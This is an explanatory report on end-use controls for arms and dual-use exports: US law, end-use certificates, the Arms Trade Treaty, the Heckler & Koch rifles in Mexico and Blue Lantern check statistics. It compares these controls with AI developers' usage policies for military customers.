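# End-use monitoring of arms and dual-use exports, and what it suggests for limits on military use of AI

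## What end-use controls are and why AI limits are compared to them

End-use controls are conditions that an exporting state sets on what happens to weapons and sensitive technology after the buyer takes delivery. Bromley (2015), in *End-Use Controls*, found that every major exporter imposes them in some form. The conditions usually ban re-export to other countries, ban re-transfer to other users, or limit who may use the goods, how and where. The exporter writes them into a certificate or contract, assesses the risk of a breach before shipping, and sometimes checks afterwards by asking for proof of delivery, collecting reports or sending inspectors. Some governments impose conditions to keep arms out of wars and others to keep technology from rivals, but a government may waive all its conditions to win a sale.

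Companies that build AI models now set similar conditions on military and intelligence customers. In February 2026, a dispute over such conditions between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly raised the question of how far a supplier can enforce them. Arms exporters have faced a version of that question for decades.

### End user and end use

The end user is the person, firm or state body that finally receives and keeps an item, and the end use is what the end user does with it. An exporter can try to control either or both. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Introduction to End User / End Use Controls for Exports of Military-List Equipment* (2014), a short guide that a group of exporting states agreed on, describes how governments commonly look mainly at the user when they export a finished weapon, and mainly at the use when they export a component that another country will build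 into its own product. The buyer may give a negative assurance, which promises not to do something, such as re-export without consent, or a positive assurance, which states what the item is for, such as "for national military use".

Suppose one country sells a thousand rifles to another country's army, which promises in writing to keep them and use them only to guard the border. A year later, a depot commander sells forty of them to a militia. This is called diversion, because the rifles have reached a user the supplier never authorized. Suppose instead that the army keeps every rifle, but its soldiers use them to fire on protesters in the capital. This is a purpose violation, because the authorized recipient has used the rifles for something it promised not to do.

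An inspector who checks the armory against a list of serial numbers has a fair chance of catching the sale to the militia, because forty rifles are missing. After the shooting of protesters in the capital, the same inspector would find every rifle in its rack. This kind of visit is a custody check. It confirms that items are present, counted and secured, but gives almost no evidence of how they were used. To learn about the shooting, the supplier needs another source, such as witnesses, video, a newspaper or the buyer's own admission.

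AI hardware has the same gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts possible checks on exported AI chips into checks on location, user identity and use. It rates three of the location checks, including on-site inspection, as highly effective. Of the two checks on use, comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business scores low, and auditing how much computing capacity a cloud provider gives each customer scores medium. These ratings are judgments rather than field results, and some of the methods are not yet in use, but the ranking fits the rifle example.

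### Three breaches in US law

The United States is the world's largest arms supplier, and its law distinguishes more kinds of breach than the rifle example does. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the government may sell a weapon only to a buyer that has accepted certain terms, which the U.S. Code lists under *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*. The buyer needs the president's consent to pass the item to anyone other than its officers, employees and agents, or to use it for purposes other than those for which the United States supplied it. It must also guard the item about as well as the US government would. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, calls breaches of these terms transfer, purpose and security violations.

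| Breach | Promise | Rifle example | What a substantial breach can cost the buyer under the Arms Export Control Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose violation | Use the item only as agreed | Soldiers fire on protesters | US credit and loan guaranties, cash sales, and deliveries still due |
| Transfer violation | Pass it to no one else without consent | A commander sells forty rifles to a militia | US credit and loan guaranties |
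| Security violation | Guard it to roughly US standards | The army leaves the depot unlocked | US credit and loan guaranties |

A breach is substantial if it involves large quantities or has grave consequences, and either the president or Congress can determine that one has occurred. Even then, cash sales and deliveries may continue if the president certifies that stopping them would significantly harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution to the contrary. The Foreign Assistance Act also requires the government to end future transfers after a substantial violation, with exceptions.

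Purpose violations are harder to establish than the table suggests. The permitted purposes, which the U.S. Code lists under *Purposes for which military sales or leases by the United States are authorized*, include legitimate self-defense, taking part in collective measures under the United Nations, and internal security. A government whose soldiers shoot into a crowd will probably say they were keeping order, which is arguably a permitted purpose if only the general list applies. The breach in the rifle example is clear only because the army had promised to use the rifles for nothing but border defense. The act allows such narrower promises and treats use outside them as a purpose violation, so the wording of the agreement between the two governments matters a great deal.

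The act therefore attaches its heaviest penalty to the breach that a supplier is least likely to see. The U.S. Code, under *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*, does require a program that gives "reasonable assurance", to the extent practicable, that buyers are using US weapons for the purposes for which they received them. But GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its checks to identify use for other purposes. Government sale agreements made since late November 1999 must also give the US the right to verify credible reports of misuse, but someone else generally has to report the misuse first.

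### Sales channels and dual-use licensing

American weapons reach foreign buyers mainly by two routes, and the route determines which department monitors them. In a government-to-government transfer, such as one under the Foreign Military Sales program, the two governments negotiate the terms, and the Defense Department monitors the items afterwards through its Golden Sentry program. In a direct commercial sale, an American company gets an export license from the State Department and deals with the foreign buyer itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* (2022) places these exports under the State Department's Blue Lantern program.

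On both routes, the US government has strong powers to stop a transfer before the goods ship, but they don't let it recover goods the buyer already has. Its own sale contracts must allow it to cancel or suspend them in unusual or compelling circumstances, and the secretary of state may revoke a company's export license without notice.

Many exports with military value are dual-use goods, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes three layers of control. Item lists require a license for named products. End-user controls, including a register called the Entity List, restrict shipments to named organizations. A catch-all control requires a license even for an unlisted product when the exporter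 knows that it will go into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. An exporter also counts as knowing if it is aware that such use is highly probable or deliberately avoids finding out. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular deal needs a license.

As CSET notes, US export controls do not apply to activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreign person. Export law therefore does not help an American developer restrict how the Pentagon uses its model. The developer has to rely on its contract and on whatever technical control it keeps.

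Two international instruments support the national systems. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, is a voluntary forum in which states exchange information and agree on good practice for exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It has no formal means of enforcing compliance, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 binds the states that join it to common rules on transfers of conventional arms.

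### AI usage policies and how models reach customers

A usage policy is a set of contractual rules on what an AI developer's customers may do with its models. It can forbid particular acts, such as building weapons or tracking people, and it normally applies to every customer, although a government may negotiate its own terms. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, stress that the question of what limits a developer may set arises in sales to governments everywhere, including the US government.

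These policies are easier to change than an arms buyer's undertaking. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement guide, an undertaking should normally stay valid for as long as the equipment remains usable, whereas a developer can rewrite its usage policy at any time. OpenAI prohibited all military use in 2021 and replaced the ban in 2024 with wording that gave few specifics, as Shoker recounts in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, thinks the wording is deliberately vague so that the company's leaders can choose later.

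How much a policy is worth in practice depends heavily on how the model reaches the customer, and there are three main ways.

When a model runs on **the developer's own servers**, the customer sends it requests over a network. The developer can in principle record those requests, block some of them, change the model overnight or close the account. Arms exporters have rarely had anything close to this much ability to see or control how their products are used.

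**In a government or third-party cloud**, the model runs on computers that the customer or another company operates, sometimes inside a defense contractor's product, and what the developer can see and stop varies by deal. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that enforcement depends less on the contract's wording than on the technical controls the developer can maintain after deployment. A developer with its own Pentagon contract also has different leverage from one whose model sits inside another contractor's platform, where a separate commercial agreement may govern its use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the controls one developer has tried to keep in classified environments: a cloud-only arrangement, filters and monitoring that OpenAI runs itself, and the involvement of security-cleared staff. OpenAI says this lets it verify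 independently that the customer stays within the limits. It has also declined to put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone. This is OpenAI's account of its own deal and doesn't establish how well the arrangement works.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the developer. A usage policy may still apply on paper. According to Shoker, OpenAI told Bloomberg that a military drone-swarm trial using its openly released models would have to comply with its policy. But the developer has no logs to read and no account to close, so its position is close to that of a country that has sold rifles to another.

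### Why compare the two, and what to ask

An arms exporter and an AI developer both hand a capability to a powerful customer and then try to limit what the customer does with it. Neither commands the customer's soldiers or analysts. Each usually has more influence before the handover than after it, and each may want the next contract badly enough to overlook a breach. But the arms exporter setting the conditions is a state with its own laws and diplomats, and it is restricting a foreign buyer, while an AI developer is a company whose customer may be the government that regulates it.

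Accounts of whether such limits are normal differ because some describe the custom for defense suppliers and others the custom for commercial technology. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who says that Pentagon contractors do not usually tell the department how to use their products, since otherwise the two sides would have to negotiate use cases in every contract. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls usage restrictions on technology extremely common. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) adds that when the US government buys commercial products, its purchasing rules limit how far it can demand more than the market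 customarily offers. The two customs conflict when the Pentagon buys commercial AI for military work, as it has been doing.

Arms exports are a field in which supplier limits on a military user have long been routine, and in which auditors, journalists and investigators have recorded how they fared. Arms, dual-use goods, spyware and AI differ enough that comparing them requires putting the same four questions to each case:

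- **What did the buyer promise?** The exact wording matters, including whether it limits the user, the use or both.
- **What could the supplier see?** A supplier may have good information about where an item is and none about what the buyer does with it. Its access may also depend on the buyer's permission.
- **What happened when the buyer broke the promise?** The supplier has to find out, decide that the conduct was a breach, and then act, and a case can stall at any of these points.
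- **What leverage did the supplier still have?** Possible sources include future sales, spare parts, software updates and the ability to switch something off.

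## End-use certificates and the Arms Trade Treaty

Buyers of exported arms make most of their promises to the exporting government in an end-use certificate, a signed document that names the end user and states the buyer's commitments. The government normally wants to see the certificate before granting a license. The certificate is therefore both evidence of where the goods are going, which may be wrong, and a promise about what will happen to them later, which the buyer may break.

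### From signature to delivery

Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Arms Trade Treaty* that when an army, police force or other state body imports arms, a senior official of its government normally signs and issues the end-use certificate. A private buyer, such as a security company, writes its own statement, which its government should then certify to show that it knows of the import and approves. Some governments don't certify these statements. Some split the work between offices, with one handling state purchases and another handling civilian firearms.

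Guidelines from the European Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and several other bodies largely agree on what an end-use certificate should contain: the names and addresses of the exporter and the end user, a description of the goods, their quantity or value, what they are for, and who is signing. They agree less on whether it should also include a contract number, an expiry date and a register number. A register number lets an exporting government ask the importing government about a particular certificate.

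The exporter's licensing office then has two checks to make. The first is authentication, in which officials establish whether the document is genuine by examining the signature, the stamp and the signatory's position, or by contacting the importing government directly. They also verify the contents by considering whether the stated buyer and use are credible, and by comparing the details with sanctions lists, their own records and public sources. Even careful authentication will not catch a genuine certificate that a corrupt minister has signed for goods he knows will go elsewhere. Not every government contacts the importing government each time. Brazil, for example, has reported that it can do so when it sees a risk.

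Once the goods have shipped, the exporter may ask for a delivery verification certificate, in which the importing country confirms that they arrived. This helps guard against diversion in transit, when a shipment never reaches the named buyer, but it does not show what happens to the goods after delivery.

In 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organization that documents weapons in war zones, analyzed 75 end-use documents that it had received from 15 countries while tracing diverted arms and ammunition. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and 14 gave its full address. Nearly half the certificates had no unique reference number, and some identified the end user only as "government". In a separate case, CAR found that a European state had approved an ammunition export even though the broker's name was blacked out on the certificate. The ammunition ended up with an armed group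 in Sudan.

The 75 documents show that governments have accepted certificates with too little detail to check. They all came from transfers in which weapons were diverted, so they can't show how common poor paperwork is in the trade as a whole, or whether better paperwork would have prevented those diversions.

### What buyers undertake

| Undertaking | What the buyer accepts | How common it is |
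|---|---|---|
| No re-export | Not to send the goods to another country, either at all or without the exporter's written consent | Nearly universal; almost all of CAR's 75 documents had such a clause |
| No re-transfer | Not to pass the goods to another user, even at home | Routine for some exporters, including Sweden for sales outside the EU |
| Declared use only | Not to use the goods for anything but the stated purpose | A familiar clause, though the stated purpose is often broad |
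| Limits on place | To keep the goods in a named region or site | Unusual; certificates normally name only a country |
| Cooperation after delivery | To confirm arrival or admit inspectors | Optional in most guidelines, but spreading |

Some limits are set outside the certificate. According to Bromley, Britain attaches government-to-government agreements to certain military sales, and these agreements cover where and how the buyer may use the goods.

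Even re-export clauses, the most common kind, had 19 different wordings in CAR's sample. Switzerland had trouble with a loosely worded clause after it exported more than 225,000 hand grenades to a Middle Eastern country in 2003. The buyer had signed a promise not to re-export them, but the next year it gave some to another government in the region, which later lost control of them. The Swiss considered this a diversion, but their form had not defined "re-export" or distinguished it from a gift or a loan. They rewrote the clause in 2012 to cover transfers without payment, and began systematic inspections abroad in 2013.

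Clauses that restrict use are harder to draft tightly. For example, a promise to keep rifles "for national military use" rules out hardly anything the buyer's own army might do with them.

### German rifles in Mexico

Heckler & Koch, a German gunmaker, started supplying weapons for Mexico's police in mid-2005. Its only customer was a branch of the Mexican defense ministry, which resold the guns to Mexican states through a central purchasing office. German officials were willing to license the sale as long as the guns stayed out of Chihuahua, Chiapas, Guerrero and Jalisco. *Heckler & Koch's illegal arms deal with Mexico* (2019), a report by the German broadcaster DW, attributes the ban to drug violence, police corruption and human rights abuses in those states.

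The compromise depended on the certificates, which listed the individual Mexican states whose police would receive the guns, rather than only Mexico, and included a promise that the guns would not leave Mexico without German consent. The company needed two licenses for each export, one from the Economy Ministry under the War Weapons Control Act and another from the federal export office under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act.

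According to BGH (2021), the ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on the criminal appeals, the certificates were authentic, since Mexican authorities had issued them, but the lists of states were untrue. At the prompting of people working for Heckler & Koch, the Mexican side listed states more or less at will and left out those that worried the German Foreign Office. In January 2007, a team leader at the company and its sales agent planned to tell the Mexican buyer which states to name.

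In one cruder deal, according to the same court's final ruling, BGH (2024), the Mexican buyer had canceled a contract for 2,020 G36 assault rifles, but the team leader arranged for the company to seek an export license for them anyway. New contracts followed, with certificates that named no particular states, and he kept these from the German authorities because he knew they would refuse. In May 2006 the company shipped 1,000 rifles under the old license, and 928 of them reached two of the states that the Foreign Office considered a problem.

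Estimates of how many rifles reached the four barred states depend on the period and shipments covered. DW's *German arms maker 'illegally exported' rifles* (2015) reports that German customs investigators counted 9,472 G36 rifles delivered to Mexico between 2003 and 2011, of which 4,767 went to those states. Thirty-six were found in Iguala, the town in Guerrero where police abducted 43 students in 2014. The regional court in Stuttgart, which dealt with shipments from 2006 to 2009, estimated that 4,219 rifles, two submachine guns and 1,759 magazines were sold on to the four states, according to the Mexican newspaper El Universal.

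In February 2019 the Stuttgart court convicted a former head of sales of exporting goods under fraudulently obtained licenses, and a former clerk of helping. It gave them suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months and acquitted three other defendants. It also ordered the company to forfeit €3,730,044, its net revenue from the shipments at issue. The forfeited sum was about a third of what Heckler & Koch earned from small arms sales to Mexico between 2006 and 2011. In March 2021 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions and most of the forfeiture, and refused to let the company deduct its production costs. It confirmed the remaining €690,699 in March 2024.

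The prosecutors had also wanted convictions under the War Weapons Control Act. They argued, in effect, that the licenses covered only the Mexican states listed in the certificates, so guns that went to other states had left Germany without a license. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a license means what its recipient could objectively understand it to mean. The Economy Ministry's licenses incorporated only the company's statement that the weapons would stay in Mexico, and the export office's licenses named "various police units in Mexico" as the end user. The certificates listing the states were required to get a license but did not become part of it.

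The judges still had to decide whether the fraud invalidated the licenses. Under German administrative law, a license obtained by deception is unlawful but stays valid until the authorities withdraw it. In criminal cases, the Foreign Trade and Payments Act treats an export under a fraudulently obtained license as an export without one. The War Weapons Control Act has no such clause, and the judges would not add one because the German constitution forbids extending criminal law by analogy. They left it to the legislature to change the statute.

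The effect is clearest in the count covering 370 rifles. The Economy Ministry licensed them based on a false certificate. The export office then issued its own license without asking for the certificate, so nobody had deceived it. The court therefore upheld both defendants' acquittal on that count.

In *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), a statement by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organization, and other groups, the lawyer Holger Rothbauer called certificates a "fig leaf" for problematic deals and said they were not worth the paper they were printed on. This goes somewhat too far, since the false certificates are the reason that two people have criminal convictions and the company lost its revenue. But the German courts punished a lie told to German officials rather than enforcing a promise by the Mexican government, and it's doubtful that Mexico had promised to keep the guns out of the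 four states. DW's 2019 report suggests that nobody asked the Mexican defense ministry for that guarantee, and questions whether the ministry even knew of the restriction. The promise about re-export doesn't help either, because guns that moved from one Mexican state to another had not left the country.

The case began with a criminal complaint that Rothbauer and the arms trade campaigner Jürgen Grässlin filed in 2010, not with a German government check on the rifles.

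### Forged certificates and broken promises

Unlike the Mexican certificates, which were real documents with false contents, some certificates are forged. In July 2006 a group of UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a certificate, apparently from neighboring Burkina Faso, for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets for RPG-7 launchers. It carried the security minister's apparent signature and the reference number 0123/SECU/CAB. The experts discovered that an authentic certificate had the same number and date, 13 June 2005, and concluded that the forger had worked from it.

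The broker named on the forgery was IVH Trading, supposedly a Ukrainian company with close links to a Hungarian firm that had no registered license to broker arms and to a Seychelles company that the authorities there had struck off in 2005. IVH Trading's listed director was a retired Ukrainian air force officer whose identity someone had apparently stolen. The experts concluded that the certificate was probably meant to enable an illicit transfer to an unknown end user, and the government of Burkina Faso later confirmed their finding.

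A copy of a genuine document may well pass a quick check of the stamp and signature, so the dependable check is to ask the issuing government whether it signed this certificate for these goods. A duplicate number doesn't prove forgery. CAR's sample included two documents that the same authority had issued five years apart under one number, probably because of bad record-keeping. Some forgeries are much easier to catch. UN experts on Somalia once published a forged certificate in the name of a state that no longer existed. Buyers still seek fakes. In 2023 the United States accused the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, of trying to use false certificates to buy weapons and route them through Mali to its forces in Ukraine.

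A buyer can also break a certificate that was genuine and plausible when the exporter checked it, and authentication at that stage cannot reveal a later breach. In 2015, Czechia licensed the export of seven Mi-24V attack helicopters to the United Arab Emirates with a clause against re-transfer. UN investigators later obtained an early 2017 procurement contract of the Libyan National Army, a force in a country under a UN arms embargo. Seven of the helicopters listed in the contract had the serial numbers of the Czech aircraft.

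After such a discovery, the exporter's main sanction is to refuse further sales, which hurts only a buyer that wants more. Bromley describes two Swedish cases. In 2009, Swedish AT-4 anti-tank weapons sold to Venezuela in the 1980s were found with the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. Sweden opened an investigation, suspended exports to Venezuela and found Venezuela's answers unsatisfactory. In 2012, Swedish recoilless rifles sold to India were found with the army of Myanmar, which was under an EU arms embargo. Sweden investigated again, but Bromley found no sign that the case affected its licensing of exports to India.

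India was a far more valuable customer than Venezuela, which received the heavier penalty. Sweden had hoped to sell India fighter aircraft, whereas its arms sales to Venezuela had already stopped in 2006 because of US re-export rules. Commercial interest may explain the difference, but as Bromley notes, it isn't the only possible explanation. India cooperated more fully, and its weapons had gone to another state rather than to a guerrilla group.

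### What the treaty requires

The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, turns parts of this national practice into international obligations. Four of its articles matter most for end-use controls.

Article 6 prohibits a member state from authorizing a transfer that would breach a UN arms embargo or the state's other relevant treaty obligations. It also prohibits authorization if the state knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

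Article 7 applies to exports that Article 6 does not prohibit. Before approving one, the exporting state must assess whether the arms could undermine peace and security, or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organized crime. It must consider measures to reduce these risks, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains, a term the treaty does not define. If troubling information emerges after the approval, the treaty only encourages the state to reassess.

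Article 8 of the treaty requires a member state that buys arms to take measures to supply relevant information when the exporting state asks for it. It lists end-use documentation as an example. This gives the exporter a legal basis for its questions, although the importer answers under its own national laws.

Article 11 requires every member involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent diversion. The exporter must assess the risk of diversion beforehand and consider ways to reduce it. A member that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", such as warning other affected states or investigating.

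Article 11 leaves much to each government's discretion. It suggests measures a state may take, such as requiring certificates or assurances or refusing the export, but makes none of them compulsory. It prescribes no wording for a re-export clause, no inspections, and no penalty for a buyer that breaks its assurances. It requires states to share information only where appropriate and feasible. The article covers complete weapons but not ammunition or parts, so an order like the one on the forged Burkinabe certificate would fall outside it, though Articles 6 and 7 do apply to ammunition.

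In 2020 the members added a Diversion Information Exchange Forum, where states that have joined or signed the treaty can discuss cases of suspected or detected diversion. It first met formally in 2022. The meetings are closed and voluntary so that officials can name brokers, routes and suspect documents without publishing intelligence or embarrassing a customer. The forum could help with a forged certificate, since a licensing officer in one country may recognize a broker that another has already caught. But it has no power to investigate or rule on a case, and outsiders can't judge how much it achieves because its discussions are secret.

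### Wassenaar and EU rules

The treaty doesn't prescribe the contents of a certificate, so states have worked these out elsewhere. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps a list of commonly used assurances, adopted in 1999 and last amended in 2022. The list separates essential items, such as information about the exporter, from optional ones, such as details of an intermediary who receives the goods on the way. It covers dual-use goods and technology as well as arms, and participating states may use it at their discretion.

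Its companion guide also touches on exports of the technology to produce a weapon. Unlike with finished weapons, there may be no shipment of numbered items to follow, so the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests that the assurance could instead tie the technology to a particular location or legal entity.

The 2008 EU Common Position goes further because it binds the member states. As revised in April 2025, it allows them to license military exports only if they have reliable prior knowledge of the end use in the destination country. This generally means a thoroughly checked certificate or similar documentation, some form of official authorization from the destination country, or both. Governments can also choose to require the buyer to accept specific verification mechanisms. A separate 2021 EU decision sets common elements for certificates covering small arms, light weapons and their ammunition,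 partly so that exporters in one member state can't win business by demanding less than those in another.

Each government still makes its own licensing decisions. The shared rules make it harder to defend a license granted on a vague or unchecked certificate, but they would not necessarily have stopped the Mexican deal, in which German officials had detailed certificates and trusted them.

### Membership, reporting and the argument over enforcement

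The treaty had at least 113 members by May 2025. China joined in 2020, but several large exporters remain outside. The United States and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia has not signed. The United States, the world's largest arms supplier, is therefore not bound by the treaty's rules on diversion, although its own law imposes many similar conditions.

Members must file an initial report on their control systems and then an annual report on their arms exports and imports. Of the 113 states that owed an initial report in May 2025, 93 had filed one, and 23 of those did not make it public. Compliance with annual reporting is worse. *The 2026 Report* (2026) by ATT Monitor, a project of the campaign coalition Control Arms, found that the reporting rate for 2024 and the share of members whose reports were meaningfully transparent were both the lowest so far.

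Fuller reporting would not necessarily reveal more about end use. *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what states disclose under the treaty and UN instruments. It found that 157 countries had described their transfer controls at least once between 2014 and 2024, but it found little information on how they assess risk or enforce their rules. States do not report who the end users are or which licenses they refuse, so outsiders can't check whether an end-use promise was kept.

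Critics are largely right that the treaty has no enforcement machinery. No treaty body can inspect a shipment, overturn a license or punish a member. The secretariat collects reports and supports meetings. Arbitration between members requires both sides to consent. The exporting government judges for itself whether a risk is overriding, often while its industry is waiting for the contract.

Defenders answer that the treaty was designed to work through national law. Articles 6 and 7 contain real prohibitions, members must enforce the laws that implement them, and litigants have invoked the treaty in domestic courts, including over arms for the wars in Yemen and Gaza. The treaty also gives a small country's licensing office a standard to cite when a minister or broker wants a quick signature. Domit and colleagues found that at least 61 of the 70 members whose initial reports are public reported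 using end-use documentation. This suggests that the practice is widespread, but not that the treaty created it, since many of these governments were asking for certificates long before 2014.

The treaty's defenders are right that it can still have force without its own enforcement body, but its effect then depends on the quality of national law. Germany had been a party to the treaty for years when its highest criminal court ruled that the Mexican end-use certificates were not part of the export licenses. Article 11 would not have required the Economy Ministry to list the permitted Mexican states in the licenses.

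## Blue Lantern checks on US commercial arms sales

The US State Department relies on paperwork for most of the commercial arms exports it licenses, as German officials did for the Mexican rifles. For a small share, it asks an American embassy to find out whether the buyer is real, ordered the goods and can keep them secure. These checks are part of a program called Blue Lantern, which dates from 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act requires the department to run such a program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it covers weapons, technical data, services such as training, and brokering.

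The State Department authorized $226.8 billion in commercial arms sales in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). Companies may ship less than their licenses allow.

### How a check works

An American company that wants to sell weapons abroad registers with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that issues export licenses. The company's license application describes the goods and names the foreign buyer and any intermediary that will handle them. DDTC checks these names against its internal watch list, which includes both banned parties and companies that only need a closer look.

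The list had about 295,000 entries in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm that summarizes State's annual reports on the program. It had grown by about 54,000 in a year, although DDTC reported only 3,750 new entries. The firm does not explain the difference in its summary. DDTC reviewed 173,514 name matches that year, or roughly 445 for every check it began, so a match on its own rarely leads to a check.

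GAO's *Export Controls* (2023) describes two other ways DDTC selects cases. Its analysts look for warning signs in the buyer, goods, country or shipping arrangements. Licensing officers, other parts of State and other departments can also refer applications they find odd. The National Law Review lists unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology and unusual shipping patterns as the program's main concerns.

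DDTC then sends a cable to the US embassy in the buyer's country, sometimes with specific questions. Embassy staff write to the host government or to the company concerned. DDTC also recommends that they visit the site, especially if the company is new to DDTC. They cable back what they found, and DDTC closes the case as favorable or unfavorable. If the embassy could not finish the check for practical reasons, such as difficult travel, DDTC may close the case as "no action".

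A check can take place at three points in a sale:

| Timing | What the embassy tries to establish | What State can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the license | Whether an unfamiliar buyer or intermediary is genuine, and whether the end user ordered these goods | Return the application, add conditions or deny it |
| After the license but before shipment (rare) | Whether new information casts doubt on a sale State has approved | Suspend or revoke the license |
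| After shipment | Whether the named parties received the goods and are using them as the license allows | Suspend or revoke the license, which stops only goods not yet shipped |

Revoking a license after the first delivery can still stop later shipments, because a license normally lasts four years or until the company has shipped everything authorized.

In fiscal 2019 State added a variant of the check for foreign defense companies that another foreign company has bought. These checks examine the company's management and security controls, because a new owner might pass on American technology. State had done about 50 of them by the time of GAO's audit and usually leaves them out of its totals.

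### After an unfavorable result

DDTC updates the watch list after an unfavorable check, so the foreign company is flagged the next time an American exporter applies to sell to it. This can be a serious penalty for a dealer that depends on American parts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that in fiscal 2019, unfavorable cases led DDTC to recommend denying, returning, or removing a party from more than 130 license applications.

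Formal enforcement is much less common. DDTC conducted 4,361 checks in fiscal years 2013 through 2021 and referred 85 unfavorable ones, about 2%, to its compliance office. Over the same period that office received 8,547 voluntary disclosures, about a hundred times the number of referrals, mostly from American exporters reporting that they might have broken the rules. Exporters have a reason to disclose violations because State may reduce the penalty, but a foreign buyer who secretly resells a shipment has no such reason, and the American exporter may never find out.

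### Results since 2019

In fiscal 2025 DDTC began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases, some begun in earlier years, and found 27% unfavorable. These figures come from the law firm's summary of State's report. The rest of this table comes from the firm's summaries for earlier years, including *Defense Export Checks Find More Problems* on 2021 and *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* on 2022.

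| Fiscal year (2023 not included) | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Share unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 101 | 56% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | about 43 | 24% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | more than 390 | more than 350 | about 95 | 27% |

The 2019 row is doubtful because the firm's summary for that year first gives the unfavorable share as "more than 40 percent" and then reports 101 cases out of 181, which is 56%.

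Figures for earlier years aren't comparable, because State changed its method of counting in 2019. It had previously counted every license application that a check might indirectly affect, and now counts only those with a direct bearing on the check. State said the old method could include irrelevant cases and give false assurance. State reported 466 checks begun in 2018, and Export Law Blog gives 820 for 2012. The apparent drop from 466 to 187 is therefore at least partly due to the new counting method.

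Since 2019 the number of checks begun has roughly doubled, while the unfavorable share has moved up and down without a clear direction. The reasons have changed more. Refusal to cooperate, a category that has included parties who simply failed to respond, accounted for 4 cases in 2019, 29 in 2021, 32 in 2024 and 55 in 2025, when it was the leading cause. The other causes listed for 2025 were:

- derogatory information about a foreign party, or a judgment that it was unreliable (29 cases)
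- failure to confirm that someone had ordered or received the goods (20)
- failure to confirm that the foreign party existed (9)
- lack of secure storage (5)

Together with the refusals, these add up to 118, more than the roughly 95 unfavorable cases, so DDTC presumably records more than one cause for some cases. Even so, more than half of the unfavorable cases in 2025 seem to have involved a refusal. Buyers may have become less willing to answer American officials, or State may have become quicker to close a case when nobody replies.

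Regional figures are too erratic to mean much. The unfavorable share in South and Central Asia fell from 50% in 2022 to 17% in 2024, then returned to 50% in 2025. The region accounted for only about 2% of the checks begun in 2024, or around six, so one case could move the rate by many points.

### Why 27% is not a diversion rate

State checks very few of its licenses. In fiscal 2021, the latest year for which GAO gives a total, it began checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, or 1.5%. If the total was about the same in 2025, that year's 390 checks covered about 2%. For firearms alone, GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports 376 checks against 31,176 license applications in fiscal years 2017 through 2019, or 1.2%.

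DDTC picks these cases because something about them looks wrong, so the results are weak evidence about the licenses it doesn't check. Suppose State issues 20,000 licenses in a year and checks the 400 most suspicious, and 108 of the checks, or 27%, find a problem. The program would report 27% however common problems were among the other 19,600 licenses. The overall rate would be about 0.6% if one in a thousand of those had a problem, and more than 5% if one in twenty did.

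For the same reason, a change in the unfavorable share is hard to interpret. The share fell from 36% to 27% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of checks begun rose by about a third. Buyers may have behaved better, or State may have worked further down its list of suspicious applications and reached more harmless ones. Better targeting would raise the share even if buyers overall behaved no worse.

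The mix of goods checked also affects the results. About 73% of State's firearms checks in 2017 through 2019 were favorable. In 2022, only 3 of 36 firearms checks were unfavorable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. Between those periods, the Commerce Department took over responsibility for most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms, so State was checking a different set of sales in 2022.

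State could estimate the overall rate by also checking some licenses at random. If 400 random checks turned up no problems, it could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.75%, provided that the checks reliably caught problems. Those checks would cost about as much as the whole current program, and most of the visits would be to ordinary customers. It makes sense for State to use most of its few hundred checks a year on suspicious cases, as long as nobody treats the results as an estimate of the overall rate.

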